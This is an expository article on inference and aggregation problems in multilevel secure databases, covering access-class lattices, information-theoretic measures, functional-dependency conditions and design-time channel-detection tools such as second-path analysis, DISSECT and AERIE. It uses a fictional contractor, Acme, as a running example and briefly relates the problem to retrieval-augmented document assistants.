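# Inference and Aggregation in Multilevel Secure Databases, and What They Imply for Language Models That Combine Documents

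## Security labels, and why they do not stop deduction

In a multilevel secure database, records carry security labels and users see only the records their clearances cover. This lets people with different clearances use the same database. However, a user who reads only permitted records can sometimes deduce a classified fact from them. Researchers who designed these databases studied this difficulty from the early 1980s onwards and called it the inference problem. A related difficulty is the aggregation problem, in which a collection has a higher classification than any of its items. The inference problem also arises when a language model searches documents for a user and combines what it finds.

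Suppose an employee reads two documents she is cleared to read, and from the two together deduces something she is not allowed to know. The information has leaked even though no one gave her a forbidden document, the software checked her clearance correctly both times, and each author chose a defensible label.

### Clearances, labels and the two rules

A label usually has two parts. The first is a level from a fixed ranking, such as UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The second is a set of categories, also called compartments, which mark special subjects such as cryptography. Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, call the whole an access class. Data have an access class (their classification) and so do users (their clearance). Writing *l* for a level and *C* for a set of categories, one access class dominates another under this rule:

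(*l*₁, *C*₁) ≥ (*l*₂, *C*₂) exactly when *l*₁ ≥ *l*₂ and *C*₁ contains every category in *C*₂.

A user may read an item if the user's clearance dominates the item's classification. Some access classes have no order between them. For example, neither a SECRET clearance for cryptography nor a SECRET clearance for nuclear matters dominates the other. But any two access classes have a least upper bound, which is the lowest class that dominates both. It has the higher of their two levels and all the categories of both. Any two classes also have a greatest lower bound, and an ordering with both bounds for every pair is called a lattice.

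A system uses the least upper bound to label a result that it calculates from several sources. If one source is SECRET and the other CONFIDENTIAL, the result is SECRET. But the least upper bound of SECRET and SECRET is SECRET, so this rule can never label a combination higher than its highest source. Denning and colleagues give an example from a database of cargo flights. One table gives the weight of each kind of item and another gives the number of items on each flight. Both figures are SECRET, but the total weight of the load is supposed to be TOP SECRET. A reader with a SECRET clearance who sees that an item weighs 50 kilograms and that a flight carries 40 of them can multiply to get the total, whether or not the database stores it. Any two of the three figures determine the third, so it is unsafe to label any two of them lower than the remaining one.

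Most multilevel systems take their rules for reading and writing from a model that D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to give "security" and "compromise" exact meanings for computer systems in general. The developed model has two main rules, which Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reviews:

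- Under the simple-security property, a user, or a program running for that user, may read an item only if the reader's access class dominates the item's.
- Under the \*-property (read "star property"), a user or program may write to an item only if the item's access class dominates the writer's.

The second rule prevents a program started by a TOP SECRET user from copying what it reads into an UNCLASSIFIED file. This arrangement is called mandatory access control because the system applies both rules even if a file's owner objects. Both rules apply to each read or write separately, regardless of what the reader already knows.

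American practice requires a person to have both a clearance and a need for the information in their work. *NCSC Technical Report* 005, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, divides this need-to-know into two kinds. For formal need-to-know, an authority admits people by name to compartments, and the system enforces this as part of the label. According to the textbook *Security Engineering*, the United States and allied governments have long used codewords alongside classifications. Informal need-to-know is the judgement of whoever holds the document, and computers usually implement it as discretionary access control, in which users grant one another permissions. An employee who breaches an informal rule may lose their job, while disclosing classified information to someone without the clearance can lead to prison.

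According to Ashby and colleagues, all the inference and aggregation research up to their time concerned classified information rather than informal need-to-know. Ordinary office file permissions are much closer to informal need-to-know. Deduction works the same way in both settings, but anyone who applies the old results to an office should remember that they came from research on classified information.

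### Acme's projects and their sponsors

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a project, and each column holds one attribute, such as a title. One or more columns form the primary key, whose value is unique to each row. A table can refer to another by storing that table's key values in a column of its own, called a foreign key. A query can join the two tables by matching these values. If a projects table stores client numbers from a clients table, anyone who can read both tables can list every project with its client.

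Ashby and colleagues illustrate their survey with a fictional contractor, the Acme Technology Company, which does research for government agencies and commercial firms. Its database describes employees, their education, research projects, critical technologies and clients. Under one rule, a LOW user may read about projects and clients, but the link between a project and the client sponsoring it is HIGH. The designer therefore leaves the client foreign key out of the projects table and puts the project-client pairs in a third table, where everything is HIGH, including the column names.

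The original scheme has three labels (UNCLASSIFIED, LOW and HIGH), and it makes some projects HIGH outright because they use critical technologies. Keeping only LOW and HIGH, and only projects that LOW users may read, simplifies the scheme without affecting the argument.

Suppose that one project's description mentions trials at a desert airfield, and that the client table contains just one organisation with an address there. A LOW user who reads both rows can make a good guess at who is sponsoring the project, even though the third table remains hidden. The sponsor's identity is a protected fact, meaning a fact that a given user is not allowed to learn, whether or not any record states it. The two rows together form an inference channel, a route by which a protected fact can be deduced, fully or in part, from data the user may read.

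A document assistant does a similar job with text. It is a language model that retrieves permitted documents, meaning those its user is authorised to read, and answers from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In a common design, software first cuts the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the content of each one. When the user asks a question, the software converts it to numbers in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It drops any passage from a document the user may not open and puts the rest in the model's input with the question. The model then writes a single answer from all of them. If Acme kept its project descriptions and client records as text, both could be permitted documents, and the two telling passages could arrive in the model's input together. A database user has to think of comparing the two rows, but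 the assistant could combine the two passages when its user has only asked for a summary of the project.

### Disclosure, inference, aggregation and covert channels

Ashby and colleagues distinguish four things that discussions of leaks often conflate. One is direct disclosure, in which the system shows a user data that is itself labelled, or should be labelled, above the user's clearance. At Acme, this would happen if a faulty program displayed the HIGH table to a LOW user. It would also happen if an employee with a HIGH clearance, logged in at LOW, typed the sponsor's name into a project description, because the system would follow its rules by labelling the row LOW and showing it to everybody.

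In inference, a user deduces a protected fact without being shown it, often with less than full certainty. A real case came up at a 1991 database security workshop (Burns 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). Victoria Ashby of MITRE had been reading the guides that tell military staff how to classify information. In one of her examples, individual cargo movements were unclassified, but the plan that determined them was classified. Someone who watches enough of the movements can start to reconstruct the plan.

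The sources disagree a little about aggregation. In his paper for the same workshop, Sushil Jajodia of George Mason University treats it as part of the inference problem. His example is an organisation whose telephone directory is classified as a whole, although the individual entries are not. Ashby and colleagues treat inference as a vulnerability and aggregation as a type of classification rule, which officials often write to reduce that vulnerability. The second usage is more helpful for Acme. The rule that project and sponsor together are HIGH is an aggregation rule (of the kind called data association), and the deduction from the desert airfield is an inference that bypasses it.

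In a covert channel, a program with HIGH access deliberately signals to a LOW program through a side effect that the access rules do not cover, for instance by locking and releasing a shared resource in an agreed rhythm. Jajodia points out that this takes two active agents, one HIGH and one LOW, and a code between them. Inference takes only the LOW user, and all the data involved is LOW data that people entered in the normal course of their work. Ashby and colleagues add that an inference gives the same result even if the HIGH fact was never in the database, whereas a covert channel has nothing to send unless the HIGH data exists.

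This difference limits what better security engineering can do. The US Department of Defense graded systems from D up to A1 under its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Grade B1 requires mandatory access control. Higher grades require increasing assurance that the controls work, especially against covert channels, and A1 requires formal verification. These requirements aim to ensure that the system releases an item only to people cleared to see it. The Acme deduction starts from two items that the system released correctly. Ashby and colleagues therefore judge that an A1 system prevents inference no better than a B1 system, and Jajodia also says that meeting every A1 requirement does not prevent it. The two judgements are not independent, since Jajodia co-wrote the first version of the Ashby survey, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their authority.

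Stricter enforcement would prevent the leak in one of Jajodia's examples. An unclassified table lists employees and their projects, and a Secret table lists projects and their types. An uncleared user asks for the names of all employees whose project appears in the Secret table. The answer contains only unclassified names, but it reveals which employees' projects are in the Secret table. The system used HIGH data to produce a LOW answer, which it could not do if it evaluated each query using only data within the user's clearance. That restriction would not prevent the inference in the desert airfield example, because the query there reads no HIGH rows.

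On this analysis, the disclosure of Acme's sponsor is the fault of the labels taken as a set, and the people who decided what LOW users may read are responsible for it. Ashby and colleagues assign the problem to the system's developers, the agency buying it and the authorities that approve it for use, and they note that the evaluation criteria contain no requirement on inference. Raising every label is not a practical solution. If Acme made everything HIGH and gave everyone a HIGH clearance, unauthorised inference would be impossible only because every user would be authorised to see everything. People would hold clearances they should not have, and staff would spend their time downgrading documents by hand before sending them to anyone outside. Labels are therefore kept low so that people can do their work, which also makes deductions possible.

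### From Woods Hole to the 1996 survey

The research programme goes back to a 1982 summer study on multilevel database security at Woods Hole, sponsored by the Air Force Studies Board of the US National Academy of Sciences. Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann led a group that examined views, which are stored definitions of a set of data, as a way to classify information by its content and context. The group thought the idea worth pursuing and listed many open problems. SRI International, a research institute in California, took it up with the company Gemini Computers in a three-year project to design a database that would meet grade A1. The Air Force largely funded the project, which became SeaView. The 1987 paper by Denning and colleagues describes SeaView's early design.

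Honeywell worked on a rival system, LOCK Data Views, which did part of its inference control while handling queries. Paul Stachour and Bhavani Thuraisingham published its main design paper in 1990, according to a bibliography by Clifton (1996). Thuraisingham had already proposed, also at Honeywell, that a multilevel database should contain its own reasoning program, and argued in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* that this would help with the difficulties of implementing a security policy.

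At the 1991 workshop, Joe Giordano of Rome Laboratory, the Air Force body that sponsored it, announced that delivering the SeaView prototype would complete the agenda set in 1982. In the same volume, Jajodia called inference an open question. A later survey by Ashby and colleagues, a National Computer Security Center *NCSC Technical Report* (1996), was the first of five volumes on topics that the evaluation criteria had left out. There was still no multilevel database on the market that could solve the inference problem, and Ashby and colleagues concluded that no general solution was possible, because a system cannot account for human reasoning or for what users know that it does not store.

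## What an inference channel is and how it has been defined

Ashby and colleagues say that partial solutions are still possible if researchers first limit the scope of the problem. Defining an inference channel as a route to a protected fact does not specify what the user already knows, which kinds of reasoning count, or how much partial knowledge is too much. The simplest definition depends only on what the user ends up knowing, not on the reasoning used to get there.

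### Known and invisible data

This approach began with statistical databases, which answer questions about groups but hide individual records. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) describe two sets of data elements for a user. KNOWN contains the elements the user knows, and UNKNOWN contains those the user is not permitted to know. Each answer adds to KNOWN, and the user has compromised the database once the two sets share an element.

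Dobkin and colleagues give an example with nine political contributors, in which users may ask only for the total given by everyone who shares some attribute. Contributors 4, 5 and 6 are the sugar industry, and together they gave $120,000. Contributors 1, 4 and 5 are the northeast, and together they gave $90,000. Both totals include contributors 4 and 5, so the difference shows that contributor 6 gave $30,000 more than contributor 1. A user who already knows that contributor 1 gave $60,000 can conclude that contributor 6 gave $90,000. Dobkin and colleagues point out that the user doesn't need this prior knowledge, because the twelve permitted totals together determine every contribution. Their formal test for a compromise is that every database that would have given the same answers has the same value for the item in question, so it counts only conclusions that are certain.

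In 1986 Dorothy Denning applied the same idea to multilevel databases. For each user, she divided the data into a VISIBLE set, which the user may access, and an INVISIBLE set. A third set, KNOWN, contains whatever the user has learned from queries or elsewhere. An inference problem exists exactly when INVISIBLE and KNOWN overlap. At Acme, the pair that links the desert project to its sponsor is in the INVISIBLE set for a LOW user. If that user works out who the sponsor is, by any means, the pair enters KNOWN and there is an inference problem.

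Nobody can list everything in KNOWN. Jajodia, in the workshop volume that Burns edited, called this the biggest problem in deciding whether an inference is possible. Denning and many others therefore adopted the closed-world assumption, which simplifies the problem by supposing that users reason only from what the database contains. According to Ashby and colleagues, this still covers stored values, table and column names, constraints, statistics and other derived data, the presence or absence of a record, and changes over time. It leaves out specialist knowledge of the subject, common knowledge and common sense. The Acme deduction relies on common sense, because the user has to suppose that a client is likely to hold trials near its own site.

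The closed-world assumption also requires the conclusion to be in the database. In the cargo example, if nobody stores the total weight, it is not an element of INVISIBLE, yet the labels are just as unsafe. Denning and colleagues dealt with this by letting designers declare derived data alongside stored data, though they did not think it necessary or practical to declare every conceivable derivation.

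### Closure under inference

In 1984, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that includes the user's reasoning. The notation *x* → *y* means that a user can infer *y* from *x*. They require this relation to be reflexive (*x* → *x*) and transitive (if *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*). A set is inferentially closed if it already contains everything that a user can infer from its members. For an access class *L*, *E*(*L*) is the set of all possible responses whose classifications *L* dominates. An inference problem exists at *L* if *E*(*L*) is not inferentially closed.

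At Acme, *E*(LOW) contains the project description and the client's address but not the sponsor's identity, which is HIGH. If the two rows together imply the sponsor, *E*(LOW) is not closed. Here *x* has to stand for a set of items, because neither row is enough alone. Closure depends on the labels and the rules of inference, not on what users have asked, so a designer could in principle check it before anyone logs on.

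Around 1990 two British researchers, Cordingley and Sowerbutts, used a similar condition to define what they called a static inferentially secure database, in which anything a user can infer from facts at or below some level must itself be at or below that level. They separately treated dynamic inference, in which a user learns something by combining database operations with knowledge of how the database is organised.

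Goguen and Meseguer did not commit to a particular set of inference rules, but they noted that for most systems of interest, whether a fact follows from a set of facts is at best semidecidable. Some procedure will eventually confirm that the fact follows if it does, but may run forever if it doesn't. Such a procedure can prove that there is a leak, but security requires showing that there is none. If it has run for a week and found nothing, the labels could still be unsafe.

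Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI, writing in the Burns volume, say that propositional logic can model most ordinary databases. The question is decidable in propositional logic, although answering it may take a great deal of computation. It is undecidable in first-order logic, which allows rules about every member of a class, such as "all birds can fly". Systems that store general rules as well as records may need first-order logic.

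### Measuring partial inference

Under both definitions so far, a user either has the protected fact or does not. In 1986 Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure for the cases in between, using information theory. Let *H*(*y*) be the uncertainty about *y*, and *H*ₓ(*y*) the uncertainty that remains about *y* given *x*. Their measure is the proportion of the uncertainty that *x* removes:

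INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*ₓ(*y*)) / *H*(*y*)

An INFER value of 0 means that *x* gives no information about *y*, and a value of 1 means that *x* determines *y*. With *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits. Suppose Acme has eight clients, two in each of four regions, and each is equally likely to be a project's sponsor. The uncertainty about the sponsor is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the project description reveals the sponsor's region, two candidates remain and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. INFER is then (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

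Ashby and colleagues value the measure because it treats inference as a matter of degree and expresses the size of a leak. But a low value can be misleading because, in standard information theory, *H*ₓ(*y*) is an average over the values that *x* might take. Suppose one of Acme's eight clients is in the desert and the other seven are in the capital. A project's location in the desert identifies its sponsor, while a location in the capital leaves seven candidates, or about 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average is ⅞ × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so INFER is only about 0.18. Anyone who used that figure to decide whether the location was safe to release would miss that it exposes the desert client.

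Denning and Morgenstern raised two objections to their own measure. One is that *H*ₓ(*y*) is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. The Acme example stipulates the numbers, but a real user's uncertainty depends on what they already believe about each client.

The other objection is that the measure takes no account of how much computation an inference requires. With few exceptions, anyone who has an encrypted message can recover the original by trying every possible key. The encrypted text therefore determines the original, and INFER counts this as a complete inference, even though trying all the keys is hardly practical. (The 1996 survey prints *H*ₓ(*y*) = 1 for this case. By the formula, a complete inference has *H*ₓ(*y*) = 0 and INFER = 1, so the printed value looks like a slip.)

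### Morgenstern's sphere of influence

In 1987 and 1988 Morgenstern used INFER to build a fuller theory. He begins with data that a user has, called the core, which may include constraints and relationships as well as values. The core's sphere of influence is everything the user can infer from it. Inferences can be partial, so the theory sets a threshold. A statement belongs to the sphere if the core reduces the uncertainty about it by at least that proportion.

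A program finds the sphere by forward chaining. It works out what follows from the core, adds the results, and then does the same with the enlarged set. Starting from Acme's LOW rows and a rule connecting trial sites to clients, it would derive the sponsor of the desert project.

Partial inferences, unlike ones that are certain, become less reliable when chained. Suppose an argument has three steps, each right nine times out of ten. If the steps fail independently and any failure spoils the conclusion, the conclusion is right only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A program therefore has to carry the uncertainty from step to step, or it will put too much in the sphere.

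Morgenstern looks for inference channels by starting with a protected item and chaining backward to all the data that contributes to inferring it. A channel exists if a user can infer something about the item from data whose access class is lower than the item's or not comparable with it. An example of the second case is someone with a SECRET clearance for cryptography who infers a SECRET fact about nuclear matters.

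At Acme, the backward search would start from the link between project and client and collect the project descriptions, the client addresses and anything else that bears on that link. This is probably more useful than the sphere to someone who has to correct the labels, because it finds the LOW items that matter for one particular secret. The forward search finds everything that follows from the LOW data, most of which will be harmless.

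### Functional dependencies

All these definitions need some account of which inferences a user can make. Database designers already write down one kind of rule that supplies it. A column or set of columns *X* functionally determines *Y*, written *X* → *Y*, if no two rows can have the same value for *X* and different values for *Y*. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a company in which everyone of the same rank has the same salary. Rank is SECRET and salary is TOP SECRET. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

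| Employee | Rank (SECRET) | Salary (TOP SECRET) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 3 | 52,000 |
| Brook | 4 | 61,000 |
| Costa | 3 | 52,000 |
| Diaz | 4 | 61,000 |

Ahmed has a SECRET clearance, so he can read the names and ranks. He knows his own salary, and since Costa has the same rank, he can infer hers. He can infer that Brook and Diaz earn the same salary, but not how much it is. To work out a salary, he needs to know both the dependency and the mapping from ranks to salaries. Su and Ozsoyoglu cautiously assume that users know the mapping for every dependency.

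They prove that a simple condition on labels is enough to prevent these inferences. For each dependency *X* → *Y*, at least one column in *X* must have a level at least as high as that of every column in *Y*. In the example, this means raising rank to TOP SECRET. The dependencies may imply exponentially many others, but if every dependency on the original list meets the condition, the implied ones cannot cause a compromise either, so the designer needs to check only that list. Finding the least restrictive set of labels to raise is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

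The condition prevents only complete inferences. In another of their examples, a student's grades determine the grade average, which is classified higher than the grades. Raising the level of a single grade column satisfies the condition. But with ten equally weighted courses graded from 0 to 4, a user who sees the other nine grades can still place the average within an interval 0.4 wide. INFER would register this partial inference, which the test for functional dependencies misses.

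Su and Ozsoyoglu also cover multivalued dependencies, which can reveal hidden rows rather than hidden columns. In their example, each row lists a mission, a warship and a weapon, and every ship on a mission carries the same weapons. If a user can read one row showing a ship with a certain weapon and another showing a second ship on the same mission, the user can deduce that the second ship also carries that weapon, even if the row recording it is above the user's clearance.

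Real rules are often looser than this. Hale, Threet and Shenoi (1994), whose work Ashby and colleagues review, defined imprecise dependencies, such as "engineers have starting salaries about 40K", and treated chains of them as inference channels. Under their scheme, the database administrator lists the acceptable channels. Any other channel is a potential compromise if its information is at least as precise as that from an acceptable channel.

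Some dependencies hold in the current data although no designer declared them. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, from the University of California, Davis, criticises existing detection methods for concentrating on dependencies in the database schema, the formal description of its tables, when users can also exploit dependencies in the data. For example, a desert address identifies one of Acme's clients only because no other client has an address there. It would stop doing so if Acme took on a second client in the desert.

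### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

By 1991 Garvey, Lunt and Stickel had concluded that Morgenstern's closure was appealing in theory but impractical to implement. They proposed using methods from artificial intelligence to classify channels by what it would take to prove the HIGH fact.

A deductive channel (called a "logical channel" in the 1991 paper) exists if the HIGH fact can be formally proved from LOW data alone. Suppose one of Acme's LOW tables gives the invoice numbers for each project, and another gives the client for each invoice. A LOW user can join the two and find every project's sponsor without assuming anything.

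An abductive channel exists if the user can complete the proof by adding some assumptions. Abduction is reasoning to an explanation. Given a theory *T* and a statement *Q* that *T* does not prove, the reasoner looks for assumptions *A* such that *T* and *A* together prove *Q*. In the desert airfield example, the LOW rows alone do not prove who the sponsor is, but they do if the user assumes that trials beside a client's site are for that client.

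A probabilistic channel exists if the likelihood of the inference is above an acceptable limit. Suppose two of Acme's clients had sites near the airfield, and one was known to have sponsored four of the last five projects there. A LOW user might reasonably estimate about an 80% chance that it also sponsored this one. That is a channel if Acme's limit is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

The SRI authors considered abduction the best model for most channels that involve strictly logical inference, because these channels usually depend on something that an ordinary user knows and the database does not contain. In their example, one LOW table contains employees' names and another contains salaries with start dates, while the table that links them is SECRET. Colleagues often know when someone joined, and if only a few salary records have that start date, they can match the person to one salary or a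 short list of salaries. The SRI authors call a column like start date an "almost key" because it nearly identifies a row.

With enough assumptions a user can prove anything, so the definition needs some limit. SRI's method forbids assuming a fact that is itself HIGH, and assigns a cost to each assumption and each proof step. If assumptions have infinite cost, only deductive channels remain. The cost of an assumption can reflect how likely a user is to know it, and the cost of the steps reflects the effort of reasoning, which INFER leaves out. The authors expected a channel to be less serious if it needed a longer proof, because the user would have to work harder. That is plausible for someone reasoning by hand, but less so if software can carry out the steps.

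Likelihoods remain hard to estimate, as Denning and Morgenstern had found. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel suggested using the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which belief can be assigned to a set of possibilities without being divided among its members. Their example is an aircraft whose destination is sensitive, although its range, payload and departure airfield are LOW. Suppose these leave six possible airports. An ordinary probability calculation needs a figure for each airport, such as one in six, even if there is no evidence for it. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an analyst can assign all the belief to the six together, and the likelihood of any particular airport is then an interval, here from 0 to 1. This reflects what the user knows more accurately, but the interval is so wide that it contains any limit Acme or the Air Force might set, so someone still has to judge whether the channel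 is serious.

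## Finding and closing inference channels when a database is designed

A few dozen tables can be joined in more ways than a database's designer is likely to think of, so from the late 1980s onwards several research groups worked on tools that search a design for inference channels while the labels are still easy to change. Most of these tools look for a route through LOW data to a relationship that the designer has labelled HIGH.

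### Second-path analysis

Thomas Hinke proposed this kind of search in 1988 and used it in a prototype secure database at the American company TRW. Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense formally defined it in IFIP (1992), the proceedings of an International Federation for Information Processing conference on database security. In Binns's definition, a path is a chain of tables connecting two attributes. Two attributes in the same table have a path of length one, and each join adds one to the length. No table or attribute may appear twice in a path.

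Suppose that Acme's database also records who works on each project, where each employee works and which client owns each work site:

| Table | What it links | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | project and client | HIGH |
| Assignments | project and employee | LOW |
| Postings | employee and work site | LOW |
| Client sites | work site and client | LOW |

The analysis has three steps:

1. List the paths between the two attributes, here project and client. One path uses the sponsorship table alone. Another goes from project to employee, from employee to work site, and from work site to client.
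2. Calculate the label of each path, which is the least upper bound of the labels of its tables. The sponsorship path is HIGH. The longer path is LOW, because all three of its tables are LOW.
3. Compare the labels. If they differ, report a potential inference.

At Acme they differ. A LOW user can look up the staff of the desert project, see that they work at a desert test range, and find out which client owns the range. To break the path, Acme has to raise the label of at least one table in it or redesign the tables. The tool finds this channel by following links until it reaches the other attribute, so nobody has to write down a rule such as "staff usually work at the sponsor's site."

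The tool needs to be given the HIGH information. If Acme kept its list of sponsors in a locked cabinet instead of the database, LOW users could still work out the sponsor, but the tool would have nothing to compare the LOW path with. An inference tool finds more inconsistencies when it has more information, so Binns rejected the common belief that a system becomes more vulnerable as it holds more secrets.

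The method also relies on a guess about the designer's intentions. In Binns's example, one table gives each employee's grade, which is CONFIDENTIAL, and another gives the salary for each grade. The method assumes the grade is classified to hide the link between employee and salary. Two UNCLASSIFIED tables give each employee's job and the minimum grade for that job. A user who joins these to the salary table learns the employee's minimum salary, so the method reports a potential inference. Under a rival approach by T. Y. Lin of San Jose State University, people have to declare which combinations are sensitive, so this one is flagged only if someone has thought to declare it. Binns's approach requires less work from designers but raises a false alarm whenever the guess is wrong, so he wanted designers to be able to overrule it.

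Listing the paths can take a lot of computation. If any of 20 tables could join any other, there would be about 1.9 million ordered sequences of five tables. Real schemas allow far fewer joins, but Donald Marks of the US National Security Agency still thought the complexity of Binns's approach limited its usefulness. His paper is in *Research Directions in Database Security VI*, a workshop volume edited by Notargiacomo (1995).

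Binns suggested two ways to restrict the search. A tool could ignore any pair of paths above a certain combined length, since users are less likely to notice long paths. It could also give each link a probability that one value identifies the other, multiply these along the path, and ignore any path whose product falls below a threshold. Binns noted that these probabilities are hard to get right and may keep changing, whereas links are easy to count. Either limit saves time but misses some channels.

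### DISSECT and the meaning of a path

*Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems* (Qian, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) presents DISSECT (Database Inference System Security Tool), which SRI developed to help analyse multilevel schemas. Its input is a list of tables and columns with their labels and their primary and foreign keys. In the IFIP volume, the SRI team give two reasons for analysing the design instead of the stored records. They expected this to deal with a large part of the problem, and a tool would have to recheck the records every time the data changed but the design only when someone changed it.

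DISSECT looks for compositional channels, which consist of foreign keys. If Acme's tables refer to one another by foreign keys, DISSECT will find two chains of keys between projects and clients, one HIGH and one LOW. Foreign keys represent the joins the designer intended, but users can join any two columns with values in common. Suppose each project record has a contact telephone number and each client record has a reception desk number. No foreign key connects the two columns, but a user who finds the same number in a project record and a client record has probably found the project's sponsor. The SRI team call this a type-overlap channel. DISSECT can find it if the designer has declared both columns to be of type "telephone number".

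Binns treated two columns as related if they had the same name. Thomas Garvey of SRI objected, in Notargiacomo's volume, that this produces many false alarms, because columns with the same name may have nothing to do with each other. It also misses real channels between columns with different names. Garvey claimed that DISSECT's declared types would find all the paths made of meaningful relationships, and only those. This is true only if the declarations are complete. Where the designer has declared no type, DISSECT assumes there is no overlap, so a forgotten declaration hides a channel without warning.

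Even a path made of meaningful relationships may be harmless. Suppose another LOW table lists the previous employers of Acme's staff, and some of those employers are now Acme's clients. The path from project to employee to previous employer ends at a client and is LOW, so it parallels the sponsorship path. But it shows where the staff used to work, not who is paying for the project. According to Ashby and colleagues, a designer using DISSECT must judge whether two paths mean nearly the same thing. The designer can then remove the channel or ignore it, for instance because it is unavoidable.

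The SRI team also wanted DISSECT to account for knowledge outside the schema. In their example, one table gives each flight's departure time and destination, another gives its mission and a third gives its cargo. The link between a flight's departure and its mission is sensitive, but a LOW user can join the first two tables by flight number. Making the mission table SECRET blocks that join, but someone who sees that a plane is carrying weapons can still guess the mission. No key or constraint in the schema connects cargo with mission, so the team planned for DISSECT to ask the designer about such connections. They recognised that asking about every pair of columns would be a burden, since 100 columns form 4,950 pairs.

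According to Ashby and colleagues, the prototype used only a limited set of outside information and assumptions. The SRI team had expected channels that rely on strict deduction to be rarer and easier to find than those that depend on assumptions or probabilities. Much of what DISSECT could detect was compositional channels, which rely on strict deduction.

### AERIE and Merlin

Second-path analysis can protect only relationships that appear somewhere in the schema. Hinke later worked with Harry Delugach on a different approach, called AERIE (Activities, Entities and Relationships' Inference Effects). It starts with a list of inference targets, the facts that the security officer wants to protect. Hinke and Delugach describe seven classes of target in the IFIP volume: entities (physical things), activities, relationships between entities, relationships between activities, relationships between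 an entity and an activity, relationships between relationships, and rules.

A site's possession of a secret radar is an entity target. If the site orders a part that only this radar uses, anyone who sees the order can infer that the site has the radar, even if no table lists it. An example of a relationship between relationships is a list of exam grades that a teacher posts by student number but sorts by surname. Anyone who realises that the list is in surname order can match the grades to the students.

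AERIE represents both the database and a possible attacker's knowledge as conceptual graphs, a logic-based notation with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as links. In the main worked example, the target is the existence of a construction project, and the database contains an equipment manufacturer's shipping records. The specialist knowledge includes that construction involves digging, carrying and pushing, that buckets dig, that loaders carry and push, and that a backhoe has both a bucket and a loader. The tool works backward from the target through these facts to backhoes. If the database contains an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, the tool infers that there is a construction project there.

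Hinke and Delugach show that this search needs some limit to prevent false alarms. A location is not enough to identify a construction project, because everything has one. Requiring a match on half of the project's features would not help much, because a sports event also has a location, financing and employees. Hinke and Delugach therefore require evidence of digging, carrying or pushing, although this would still raise an alarm about a farmer who bought a backhoe to dig drains.

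Merlin, the prototype for testing AERIE's algorithms, was much more limited. It used functional dependencies to find second paths between columns of a schema. Its algorithm adapted a standard test for whether a designer can split a table and rejoin the pieces without creating false rows. Ashby and colleagues say that Merlin's developers knew it missed legitimate inferences and planned to extend it beyond functional dependencies and to stored data. Merlin could not find the inference from the Bridgeport order, because that inference depends on a stored record and on knowledge about equipment.

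Ashby and colleagues report that both Merlin and DISSECT could find second paths, but they give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or running times. The Alabama group wrote another program, Genie, to generate a test database containing known inferences, which would have made such measurements possible. Without these measurements, it is hard to know how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing. Hinke and Delugach list three explanations for that result: there is no inference, the tool needs more time, or a better tool would have found one.

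### Choosing which labels to raise

Ideally, designers would prevent channels by following what Catherine Meadows called the Basic Security Principle, which says that the access class of a data item should dominate the classes of all data that affect it. At Acme, the sponsor's identity affects where the staff work, so the principle would have made the postings table HIGH from the start. Applied strictly, it would probably make travel dates and equipment orders HIGH too, since the sponsor also affects those. Ashby and colleagues point out that the number of potential inferences can be very large and that nobody can anticipate them all.

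Some channels depend on a constraint, a rule that the database enforces on its data. The designer can then raise the label of either the data or the constraint. Suppose each project's contingency fund, which is LOW, must equal 15% of the sponsor's payment, which is HIGH. A LOW user who can read this rule and sees a fund of $30,000 can calculate a payment of $200,000. Acme could make the fund HIGH, but LOW users might need that figure for their work. If Acme makes the rule HIGH instead, the system will not check a LOW clerk's entries against it, so the figures may be wrong. Hiding the rule also won't close the channel if everyone in the office already knows about the 15%.

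One table can be part of several inference channels, so some choices of what to upgrade are better than others. DISSECT lets the designer give each possible upgrade a cost, which can be higher for data that LOW users need more. *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) extends the Davis–Putnam procedure, which decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to search for the solution with the lowest total cost.

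Suppose that Acme has another LOW table, project locations, which links each project directly to a work site. There are then two LOW paths from project to client, and each needs at least one HIGH table:

- Assignments (cost 6), postings (cost 2) or client sites (cost 4) must be HIGH.
- Project locations (cost 3) or client sites (cost 4) must be HIGH.

If Acme chose the lowest-cost upgrade for each path separately, it would raise postings and project locations, at a total cost of 5. Raising only client sites would block both paths at a cost of 4.

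Finding the optimal solution can take a very long time in a large database. Labeling each of 40 tables HIGH or LOW gives about a trillion combinations. A search can rule out many without trying them, but Su's NP-completeness result for functional dependencies suggests that no method will be fast in every case.

A designer can instead accept a minimal upgrade, in which lowering any raised label would reopen a channel. One simple way to find one is to start with every table HIGH and go through them once, lowering each table unless that would open a channel. If Acme starts with the highest-cost table, it can lower assignments and then client sites, but has to keep project locations and postings HIGH. The result has a total cost of 5, so a minimal upgrade does not always have the lowest cost.

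After an upgrade, the designer has to run the search again. Ashby and colleagues cite a later finding by Binns that an upgrade may open "apparently new" channels. Suppose Acme makes the postings table HIGH, but two LOW tables give each employee's telephone extension and the site where each extension is. The employee's work site is now a HIGH fact that LOW users can find through the telephone tables. Those tables were already part of a LOW path from project to client that had four links instead of three. A tool with a limit on path length could have missed this path on its first run and would find the problem only after the upgrade.

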